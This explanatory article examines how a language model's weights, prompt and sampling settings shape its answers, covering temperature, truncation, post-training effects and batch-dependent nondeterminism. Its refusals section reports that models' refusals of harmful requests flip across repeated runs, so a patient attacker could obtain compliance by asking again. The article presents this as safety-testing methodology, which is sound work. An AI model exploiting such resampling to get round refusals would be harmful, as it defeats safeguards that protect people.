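# What determines a language model's behaviour: training, prompt or sampling

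## The three inputs to an answer, and what "determined" can mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Each model has at its core a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, and some code that uses them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's question, the earlier conversation, and instructions from the developer that the user usually doesn't see. The model writes its answer one small piece at a time and normally picks each piece partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question.

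Every answer has three inputs: the weights, the prompt and the random draws. People who build or test language models often want to know which of these is responsible for a particular behaviour. A developer whose chatbot has given bad advice can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or change how it samples words, and these fixes differ enormously in cost. A tester who has seen one alarming answer wants to know whether the next thousand will be similar.

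### From data to weights

Training starts with a body of text and a set of weights, which are essentially random numbers at first. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early on, its guesses are close to random. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to make better guesses more likely, and repeats this across millions of sentences.

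The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. It produces a *base model*, which is good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant. Later stages, together called *post-training*, turn it into one. The final weights depend on the data, the starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the *training seed* fixes whichever of these are chosen at random, so two runs on identical data with different seeds end with different weights.

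The sentence about turning has several good endings, including "right", "around" and "back". A well-trained model therefore gives each possible continuation a probability, and a further step must choose one.

### One request, followed through

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. A customer writes "refund order please" to a support assistant. Models handle text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A real model chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the toy model in this example has only four, each standing for something the assistant might do next.

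The program first uses the weights to turn the prompt into a short list of numbers, here 1.0 and 0.5. Training has also fixed a pair of numbers for each candidate token. For "look up order" the pair is 2.0 and 1.0. To get the token's score, the program multiplies the first numbers of the two pairs, multiplies the second numbers, and adds the results: 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. It scores the other tokens the same way, except that it also adds a small constant to one of them. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

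| Next token | Score | Probability | Draws that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
| escalate case | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| ask to clarify | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
| deny request | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

The first random step is *sampling*, in which the program draws a number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.70, the assistant escalates the case; if it draws 0.60, the assistant looks up the order. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text, so an early draw changes the probabilities for every later token.

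The probability of a complete answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | prompt, weights) = p(token 1 | prompt, weights) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1, weights) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side, taken over every possible answer, is the *output distribution*. Nobody can write it out in full, because even with answers of just 20 tokens and 50,000 tokens to choose from, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible answers. Researchers can instead run the model many times on the same prompt and count how often each kind of answer turns up.

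The draws come from an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value, the *sampling seed*. Someone who doesn't know the seed can only describe the answer as a sample from a distribution. But the seed, weights, prompt and decoding settings together determine the answer completely, provided the computer does its arithmetic identically each time (commercial services often don't).

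### Two questions in one word

"What determined this answer?" can mean "What produced it?" In that sense, all three inputs determine every answer. The customer would get gibberish if the model still had its starting weights instead of the trained ones. A different prompt would have given the model no refund to deal with, and without some way of picking tokens there would be no answer.

We can't always assign each input a percentage of the credit for an answer. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974; reprinted as Lewontin, 2006) explains why in the case of genes and environment. If two men each lay bricks, we can divide the credit for the wall by counting each man's bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more. The refund example is like the second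 case. Its score of 2.5 is a sum of products, and in each product one factor comes from the weights alone and the other from the prompt as the weights have processed it, so no definite share of the 2.5 belongs to the prompt.

But asking what "determined" a set of answers can also mean asking what makes them differ from one another. This question can be answered with numbers, which depend on the set.

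According to the science magazine BlueSci, the psychologist Donald Hebb asked which contributes more to the area of a rectangle, its length or its width. The question makes no sense for a single rectangle, but it can make sense for a group, as Macmillan's textbook figure *A geometric analogy to heritability* shows. Take three rectangles, all 2 cm wide, with lengths of 3, 5 and 10 cm. Their areas are 6, 10 and 20 square centimetres, and length accounts for all of the difference. Now take three that are all 5 cm long, with widths of 1, 2 and 4 cm. Their areas are 5, 10 and 20 square centimetres, and width accounts for all of the difference. The 5-by-2 rectangle belongs to both groups, so whether length or width explains how its area differs from the others depends on which group it is compared with.

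A source's *variance share* is the fraction of the total variation associated with that source. In the first group, the variance share of width is zero because every rectangle has the same width, even though doubling that width would double every area.

Which input explains the variation in a model's answers depends on which input is varied. If one model answers fifty prompts, always taking the most probable token, the prompt accounts for all the variation. If fifty models answer one prompt under the same rule, the weights account for all of it. If one model answers one prompt fifty times with sampling switched on, the random draws do. All three results would be correct, but none would show that the inputs held fixed had no effect on the answers.

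Block (1995) notes in *How heritability misleads about race* that genes give people five fingers on each hand, yet most differences in the number of fingers come from accidents and problems in the womb, so genes explain very little of the variance. Conversely, when only women wore earrings, differences in earring-wearing correlated almost perfectly with a chromosomal difference, though no gene makes people wear earrings.

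In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models, each on its provider's default settings. This was reasonable because most people use the defaults, but the researchers acknowledge that an apparent difference between two models in their data may partly be a difference in sampling settings.

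### What a variance share cannot tell anyone

Lewontin was arguing against people who took high heritability (the share of a trait's variance due to genes) to mean that changing the environment would do little good. His counterexample was inherited metabolic disease. One such disease, phenylketonuria, can cause severe intellectual disability, but Block notes that a diet low in a single amino acid prevents it. Even if genes account for all the variation in a trait in today's population, a change that nobody in that population has tried can still alter the trait. Likewise, if a behaviour varied only with the weights in an experiment, adding a line to the prompt that the experiment never included might still eliminate the behaviour.

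His broader complaint was that an analysis of variance is *local*, meaning that its result holds for the particular mix of cases analysed. Suppose four rectangles combine lengths of 1 and 9 with widths of 2 and 4, giving areas of 2, 18, 4 and 36. Increasing the length from 1 to 9 adds 16 to the area of a narrow rectangle and 32 to the area of a wide one. This is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one source of variation depends on the other. The variance of the four areas (their average squared distance from the mean) is 185. If we remove a source of variation by making every width 4, the areas are 4 and 36, and the variance rises to 256. Similarly, a researcher who uses a single prompt to reduce noise can end up with more variance if models disagree sharply on that prompt.

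Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, agrees that analysis of variance (ANOVA) is the wrong tool, but disputes the claim that nobody can divide responsibility in a single case. He proposes comparing what happened with a named alternative. In his invented data, a plant of a genetically modified breed on expensive fertilizer grows 85 units tall. It would have been 30 units shorter on average fertilizer, and a plant of the normal breed would have been 5 units shorter. The figures depend on the alternatives chosen, so no division is uniquely correct, but each answers a definite question. I think he is right, and his approach helps with language models. We can answer "Did the prompt matter more than the weights?" once somebody specifies which other prompt and which other weights to compare.

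According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin, while a few defend heritability, Neven Sesardic most combatively. Part of their disagreement is over whether interactions are large enough to matter, which experiments can settle. Lewontin wanted geneticists to stop estimating shares of variation altogether, but that goes too far for language models, because someone choosing how many times to run a test can use an estimate of how much of the variation comes from sampling, so long as the prompts and models in the study resemble those in the test.

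He wanted the *norm of reaction* instead, a table showing the trait that results from each combination of genotype and environment. He thought this was impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. It is easy for a language model, because anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly and run them on any prompt, as often as the budget allows.

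### Dispositions

Each cell of such a table holds the output distribution for one set of weights and one prompt. A *disposition* is a pattern across the cells for one model. The rate of a behaviour on a prompt is the sum of p(answer | prompt, weights) over all the answers that show that behaviour. A model has a disposition over a stated range of prompts if this rate stays above a stated level, or close to a stated value, throughout the range.

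Suppose the claim is that the support assistant usually starts handling a refund request by looking up the order. On the prompt above, it does so with probability 0.637 and escalates the case about a fifth of the time, so a single run can neither establish nor refute the claim. A hundred runs would normally be enough to estimate the probability of a lookup to within about ten percentage points, but only for that prompt, and the claim is about refund requests in general.

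A model can have dispositions even when its outputs are sampled randomly, just as a loaded die is still biased when rolled. These dispositions include rare behaviour. The toy assistant denies the request outright with probability 0.019, so there is about a 38% chance that fifty runs would include no such denial. A company handling a million such requests would see about 19,000 of them.

Whether a disposition is stable depends on what changes. Four tests cover the main possibilities:

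| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | the random draws | weights and prompt | the first answer was a poor guide to the rate |
| Rewording | phrasing or layout | weights and the meaning of the request | the tendency belongs to a phrasing |
| Change of situation | the role, task or setting in the prompt | weights | the tendency covers a narrower range than claimed |
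| Retraining | the weights, through a new training seed or different or additional data | the prompts | the tendency belongs to one set of weights |

Resampling has to accompany the other three. Two runs of the same refund prompt choose different actions 53% of the time, so a tester who tried two wordings once each would see a difference more often than not, even if the wording had no effect. Haase and colleagues criticise much research on prompts for treating a single answer per prompt as the model's behaviour.

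Retraining also tests a different claim from the rest. If a second training run with the same data and method produces a model that denies refunds freely, the original assistant still has whatever disposition it had, but the data and method alone were not enough to produce it.

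## Temperature and random sampling

The toy support assistant denies a refund outright with probability 0.019. Its developer can raise or lower that probability by changing the temperature, without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt.

The program divides every token's score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula, which in plain notation, with T for the temperature, is:

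p(token k) = e^(score of k / T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, dividing the scores by a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Raising *e* to the power of each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token's probability is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 would double the scores before *e* is raised to them, and a temperature of 2 would halve them.

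| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is always e^(difference in scores / T). The first token is 7.4 times as likely as the third at temperature 1, 55 times as likely at 0.5, and 2.7 times as likely at 2. Whichever token has the higher score stays ahead at every temperature. As the temperature approaches zero its lead grows without limit, which is why "temperature zero" means *greedy decoding*, where the program always takes the most probable token. (In practice answers can vary a little even then, because of how computers do arithmetic.)

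So temperature changes the probabilities of options that the weights and prompt already allow, and the change can be large for uncommon options. With the scores from the refund example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of a denial from 0.019 to 0.0008, and raising the temperature to 2 increases the probability to 0.079. A million requests would produce about 800 denials at 0.5 and about 79,000 at 2.

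Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens' probabilities, but it can change which behaviour is most common, because one kind of behaviour can begin with several different tokens. Suppose that at some step "Yes" has a probability of 0.4, and three different ways of starting a refusal have 0.2 each. At temperature 1 the model refuses 60% of the time. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, so "Yes" has a weight of 0.16 against 0.12 for the three refusals together, and the model refuses 43% of the time. At temperature zero it never refuses.

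### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many programs also discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. The best-known rule for this is *top-p*. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) defines top-p as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen number p. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

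If p is 0.95, the refund assistant keeps "look up order", "escalate case" and "ask to clarify", which together have a probability of 0.981, so a denial is impossible at that step. Temperature alone can't rule out a denial unless it is zero, because the formula gives every token some probability at any higher temperature.

The two settings interact because most popular software applies temperature before top-p. At temperature 2, the same three tokens have a combined probability of only 0.921, so top-p also keeps the denial, which has a probability of 0.079. With a real vocabulary, the change can be much larger. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a science-fiction story written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. At one point in the story, with p at 0.9, raising the temperature from 1 to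 2 increased the number of tokens that could be drawn from 4 to 51,845.

### How one draw can change the whole answer

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses the question "Who is the current British head of state?" to show how one early draw can decide the answer. A model that starts by working out the date might write "The current year is" and then draw either 2021 or 2024. Drawing 2021 leads naturally to Elizabeth II, and drawing 2024 leads to Charles III. The two answers would differ even if every later draw were almost certain.

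Most draws matter much less than this. The paper's working assumption is that the likely alternatives at a typical step would change the phrasing but not the outcome. If so, how much a model's wording varies is a poor guide to how much its conclusions vary. Fifty answers can all be worded differently and reach the same conclusion, or share most of their text and disagree on one number.

### Average accuracy and individual answers

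Renze and Guven tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question ten times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. No model showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. GPT-3.5 also showed no significant change overall on a larger set of 1,000 questions, though its accuracy did change significantly in two of the ten subject areas. At temperatures above 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

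But the answers to individual questions did change. At temperature zero a model tended to get a question right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and at higher temperatures it got many questions right only some of the time. The average can stay the same despite these changes. Suppose a model answers one question correctly with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and each question has only two plausible answers. Greedy decoding gets the first right every time and the second wrong every time, for an average of 50%. Sampling at temperature 1 gets 70% on one and 30% on the other, which is also an average of 50%, so the change wouldn't show up in a study that reports only average accuracy.

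Those models are now old, and newer tests show more exceptions. La Rosa ran thirteen small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, without top-p or any similar rule. Default settings mostly fall between 0.6 and 1.0, so 1.3 is higher than most users would encounter. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard ten-option questions, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points mostly because they rambled until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, and wrong answers didn't become more common. Within the usual range, only Llama 3.1 8B had clearly begun to decline. The main test used 50 questions, all on business, although a second set of 50 from all subjects gave a similar pattern on three of the models.

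When a single mistake makes an answer wrong, accuracy can fall at temperatures well below 1. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) scored Microsoft's Phi-4 on whether nested expressions survived conversion into text and back. Its accuracy was 35.7% at temperature 0 and 13.9% at temperature 1. Accuracy hardly fell on simple expressions but fell by almost two-thirds on deeply nested ones, which is what we should expect if each extra token adds another chance of sampling an error that makes the answer wrong.

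Temperature seems to matter little for questions about values. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, compared temperature zero with vendors' recommended settings and found no significant difference for any of eleven models.

### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Most of the 2026 evidence suggests that this does not make them more sensitive to temperature at settings of 1 or below, even though it adds thousands of random draws that could go wrong.

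Roush and colleagues gave 175 programming problems to Qwen3.8-27B in its thinking mode. At temperatures up to 1, it solved between 61% and 64% with every truncation rule they tried. At 1.3, the share solved fell to 51% under top-p but stayed at 63% under rules that admit fewer unlikely tokens. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 factual questions, using four recent open-weight models with their reasoning settings held fixed. The share of answers with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point. *3DCodeBench* (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 models write code for three-dimensional objects with thinking set to high. The Pro model's output stayed roughly equal in quality at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, but the cheaper Flash Lite's got worse above 1.

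According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a reasoning model at a low temperature is more likely to get stuck repeating the same thoughts, which is partly why vendors usually advise settings between 0.6 and 1. In *3DCodeBench*, Flash Lite at temperature zero wrote about 63,000 tokens of thinking per object. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did better on engineering problems as the temperature rose, provided it was reasoning at length. Most of the other models in that test, which answered without reasoning, did worse as the temperature rose.

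Users can no longer set the temperature for several of the best-known models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models and that DeepSeek's accepts one but ignores it. OpenRouter (2026), which sells access to many firms' models, lists temperature and top-p among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. The provider's own settings apply instead, but this doesn't make the answers deterministic.

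### Refusals

Safety testers often send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) checked how often a second attempt would give a different result. He sent 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

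The table gives the percentage of requests on which the label changed at least once.

| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The last column counts a request as a flip if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest, so a model that refuses a request 98% of the time would still show a flip in a third of such tests. The column therefore doesn't show that the models are undecided about a quarter of harmful requests. By a stricter measure, which counts only requests where fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, the share was between 7% and 12%.

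Some of the flips were only between refusing and helping a little. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped when answers were labelled as refusal, partial help or compliance. Counting partial help as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%. The labelling model also caused some flips. Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at temperature zero, and in at least nine of them its five answers were exactly the same, so only the labels had changed.

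The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 about copyrighted material were unstable on the stricter measure, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. This fits the idea that chance decides whether a model refuses when the weights and prompt make refusal and compliance about equally likely, and has little effect otherwise.

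For Llama 3.1 8B, he also estimated how far a tester could trust a single run. At temperature 0, one run matched the majority result of five runs on 98.7% of requests. At temperature 1, it matched on 90.3%, and taking the majority of three runs raised this only to 94.8%. The models were small and the requests were plain, with no attempt at trickery, so a much larger commercial model may flip at different rates.

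### Why chance has less room in an assistant

A base model can continue most prompts in many ways. Post-training teaches it to answer in a particular manner, which concentrates probability on far fewer continuations.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the effect with a *branching factor*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual probabilities. The uncertainty at one step is minus the sum of each token's probability times its natural logarithm, and the branching factor is *e* raised to that power. The three-token example above has a branching factor of 1.6 at temperature 0.5, 2.3 at 1 and 2.8 at 2. For whole answers, the researchers average the uncertainty over all the tokens before raising *e* to that power.

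Researchers drew 50 answers per prompt from several base models and from the assistants built on them. Post-training reduced the branching factor, the effective number of equally likely next tokens, two- to fivefold overall. The reduction was greatest at the start of an answer, where in some cases it fell from about 12 to 1.2. If those figures held for three tokens in a row, the base model would have the equivalent of 1,728 equally likely openings and the assistant fewer than two.

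The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base models and assistants, because each token narrows what can sensibly follow. Inserting random text raises it again. Early draws therefore usually have more alternatives than late ones, and post-training removes most of these early alternatives, which would have had the largest effect.

Much of the narrowing may come from a few opening words. In one experiment, a base model wrote most of each answer, but a smaller assistant model supplied a word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these substitutions came near the beginning, and the branching factor fell quickly afterwards. The researchers conclude that narrow, assistant-like paths already exist in the base model and that post-training mainly steers answers onto them. The experiment shows that such paths exist, but it can't rule out that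 post-training changes other things too.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compares how much complete answers vary between the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B. Liu drew ten answers from each version to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions, and grouped answers whose wording overlapped enough. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups per question on average, and the assistant's formed 3.58. All ten of the assistant's answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

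Part of this gap comes from the set-up. Liu limited answers to 40 tokens. When he raised the limit to 200 on a subset of 50 questions, the assistant's average rose from 3.0 groups to 8.3, partly because longer texts overlap less even when they make the same point. The size of the effect also depends on how a company does its post-training. Other companies' assistants had much more variety under the original limit: 7.3 groups for a small Llama model, 7.9 for one from Mistral and 9.3 for Tulu 3, whose base model had 9.5.

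It is less clear which stage of post-training is responsible. Post-training often begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then uses pairs of answers to teach it which kind people prefer. Liu blames the second stage because single-group questions became more common during that stage in the Zephyr model. However, the average number of groups in the same experiment fell by almost the same amount at each stage. Yang and colleagues found that the first stage had the larger effect in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, and the second in the 13-billion version.

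If an assistant has fewer plausible next tokens than its base model, changing the sampling settings should affect it less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions by moving from a temperature of 0.6 with p at 0.9 to a temperature of 1 with no truncation. The base version of Llama 3 70B dropped from 78% to 63.5%, while its assistant version lost under three points. The contrast was weaker among smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 37% as a base model and from 63% to 50.5% as an assistant, so even the assistant lost about a fifth of its score. La Rosa's results suggest that how an assistant is trained also matters. Hermes 3, which a different group built on the same base as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant, lost 19 points at high temperature, while Meta's version lost 38.

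Raising the temperature doesn't restore the variety that post-training removed. When Liu raised it to 1.5, the Qwen assistant still gave just one group of answers on 38% of the questions he tried. If one token has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 and only one other token is possible, the first token still has a probability of about 0.96 at temperature 1.5.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

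A narrow distribution can still produce unlikely answers. If a behaviour has probability r in each answer and the answers are sampled independently, the probability of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A behaviour with a 1% rate has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The same calculation applies to the steps of a long task. A coding agent (a model that runs commands on a computer by itself) may issue a hundred or more commands, and Roush and colleagues point out that one malformed command can end the attempt. If each command had a 1% chance of ending the attempt, 63% of hundred-command tasks would fail. This helps explain the most dramatic result in their study, in which agents running on Qwen3.5-9B under top-p fixed 46% of the software bugs in a test set at temperature 1 and none at 1.5.

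Testers who have run a prompt several times without seeing bad behaviour usually want to know how common it could still be. If the behaviour occurs at a rate r, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − r)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 14%, so 20 clean runs rule out only rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good estimate of this limit. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

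Larsen's data show why this matters for refusals. Across his four models, there were 454 combinations of model and request in which the model fully complied at least once in 20 runs. He estimates that for half of these, someone who kept asking would need two attempts or fewer on average. The other 3,000 or so combinations had no full compliance in 20 runs, but for any one of them, 20 runs are too few to rule out a compliance rate that a patient attacker could exploit.

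All of this assumes that the tester uses the same sampling settings as the model's users. To have a 95% chance of seeing the refund assistant deny a request at least once, a tester needs about 155 runs at temperature 1 and about 3,800 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the assistant always looks up the order first, so repeated runs on that prompt would never reveal the denials that customers get at temperature 1.

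## Why answers differ even at temperature zero

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the same weights and prompt should produce the same first token every time. The second step then starts from the same text and should also produce the same token, and so on to the end. A thousand greedy runs of the refund assistant should all produce the same answer.

People who send the same prompt repeatedly to a commercial service at temperature zero often get different answers because of the way computers add numbers.

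### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

Language models often run in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078. Adding 1 to the first small number and then adding the second gives exactly 1, because BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078 and each small number alone is too small to round the total up. In FP32, which uses 32 bits,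 the two orders agree.

The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process many users' requests together in a *batch* because this is much faster. Each score comes from long sums, which are shared among the chip's many cores. With a large batch, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the program may split each sum across several cores and add the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of the additions, and so the last digits of the scores.

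A computation is *batch-invariant* if its result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. The standard software for running language models is not batch-invariant by default.

A change in the last digits usually makes no difference to the text, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others. When two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model answered the same question on two differently configured systems. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

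Once two answers differ by a token, the model is continuing a different text in each. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. But after the first mismatch, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

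### One prompt, a thousand times

The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

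All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on.

He then replaced the parts of the software whose results depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical.

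The fix made the computation slower. In a separate test on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. When Gond and colleagues had a server handle eleven requests at once, requiring a repeatable answer for just one of them cut the server's output from 931 tokens a second to about 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. They suggest that this slowdown may be why operators mostly reserve repeatable modes for debugging and verification. *Detent* (2026) found that the repeatable modes of two popular serving programs took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal, but claims near-normal speed for its own method. The Chinese developer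 DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built batch-invariant software with minimal loss of speed. The slowdown therefore seems to depend heavily on how much engineering a company puts in.

### The case against blaming parallel execution alone

A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that a graphics chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of additions varies and the results round differently. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that rounding is the underlying cause, but argues that unpredictable finishing times have almost nothing to do with why answers differ.

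Its first piece of evidence is a short test in which a graphics chip multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times. Every result was identical to the last bit, even though the chip was rounding and using many cores. The order in which cores finish matters only if they add their results to a shared total as they finish, which software for running language models rarely has them do. Usually each core handles whole sums, or the program combines the partial totals in a fixed order.

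A server that received the same batch of requests again would normally return the same answers. But the batch changes with how many other people are using the service at that moment. Users can't see or control this, so the answers vary unpredictably for them even when every calculation on the server is repeatable. The same problem affects servers without graphics chips. The Feynman experiment supports this explanation, because the fix left the cores running in parallel and removed only the dependence on batch size.

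In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text through a model twice alone and then in a batch. The second solo run never changed a token in any valid test, but batching sometimes did. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical error statistics, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. The variation therefore comes from a small set of alternative calculations, and a tester can easily miss it. For example, on one model, texts of 512 tokens showed no variation at any batch size tested, but texts of 384 tokens showed some at batch sizes of 8 and 16.

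Identical batches do not always give identical results. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that repeat runs on one type of Nvidia chip matched exactly at only 30% of positions. The cause was one library's routine for attention (the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens), and switching it off made the runs identical. Rounding also affects training. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that rounding noise alone can cause as much variation as a new training seed.

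### Longer answers and lower precision

Reasoning models are more exposed because they write more tokens before they answer, and each token is another chance for a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups (two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes). The table shows how much the BF16 results varied between set-ups, given as standard deviations (the typical distance from the average).

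| Model | Accuracy on AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy on MATH500 (points) | Answer length on AIME'24 (tokens) | Answer length on MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 1.0 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.8 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0.9 | 119 | 124 |

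The figure of 9.2 points on AIME'24 represents fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 competition problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere between set-ups. Most of those divergences must have either not changed whether the final answer was correct or cancelled out in the average. The gap in answer length is partly due to the test's token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and only 2,048 for the others.

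Higher precision removed nearly all of the variation. In FP32, only 2.2% of the first model's MATH500 answers diverged, and its AIME'24 accuracy didn't change. However, FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32 kept divergence below 3.4% and used about a third less memory than using FP32 for both.

### How close a close call has to be

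*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examines the models' probabilities, which can shift without changing any words. The researchers gave ten test questions to four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, on four types of chip. They ran each question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions and compared the runs only up to the first difference in the text.

Over 50 runs, the highest and lowest values were less than 0.01% apart for about 90% of the recorded probabilities, and the gap reached 5% for about 1% of them. These figures understate how much probabilities can vary, because most of those recorded were close to zero and could change very little. The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 or 1. The pattern was similar on every model and chip, and it also held for Google's Gemma 3 at sizes from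 270 million to 12 billion weights.

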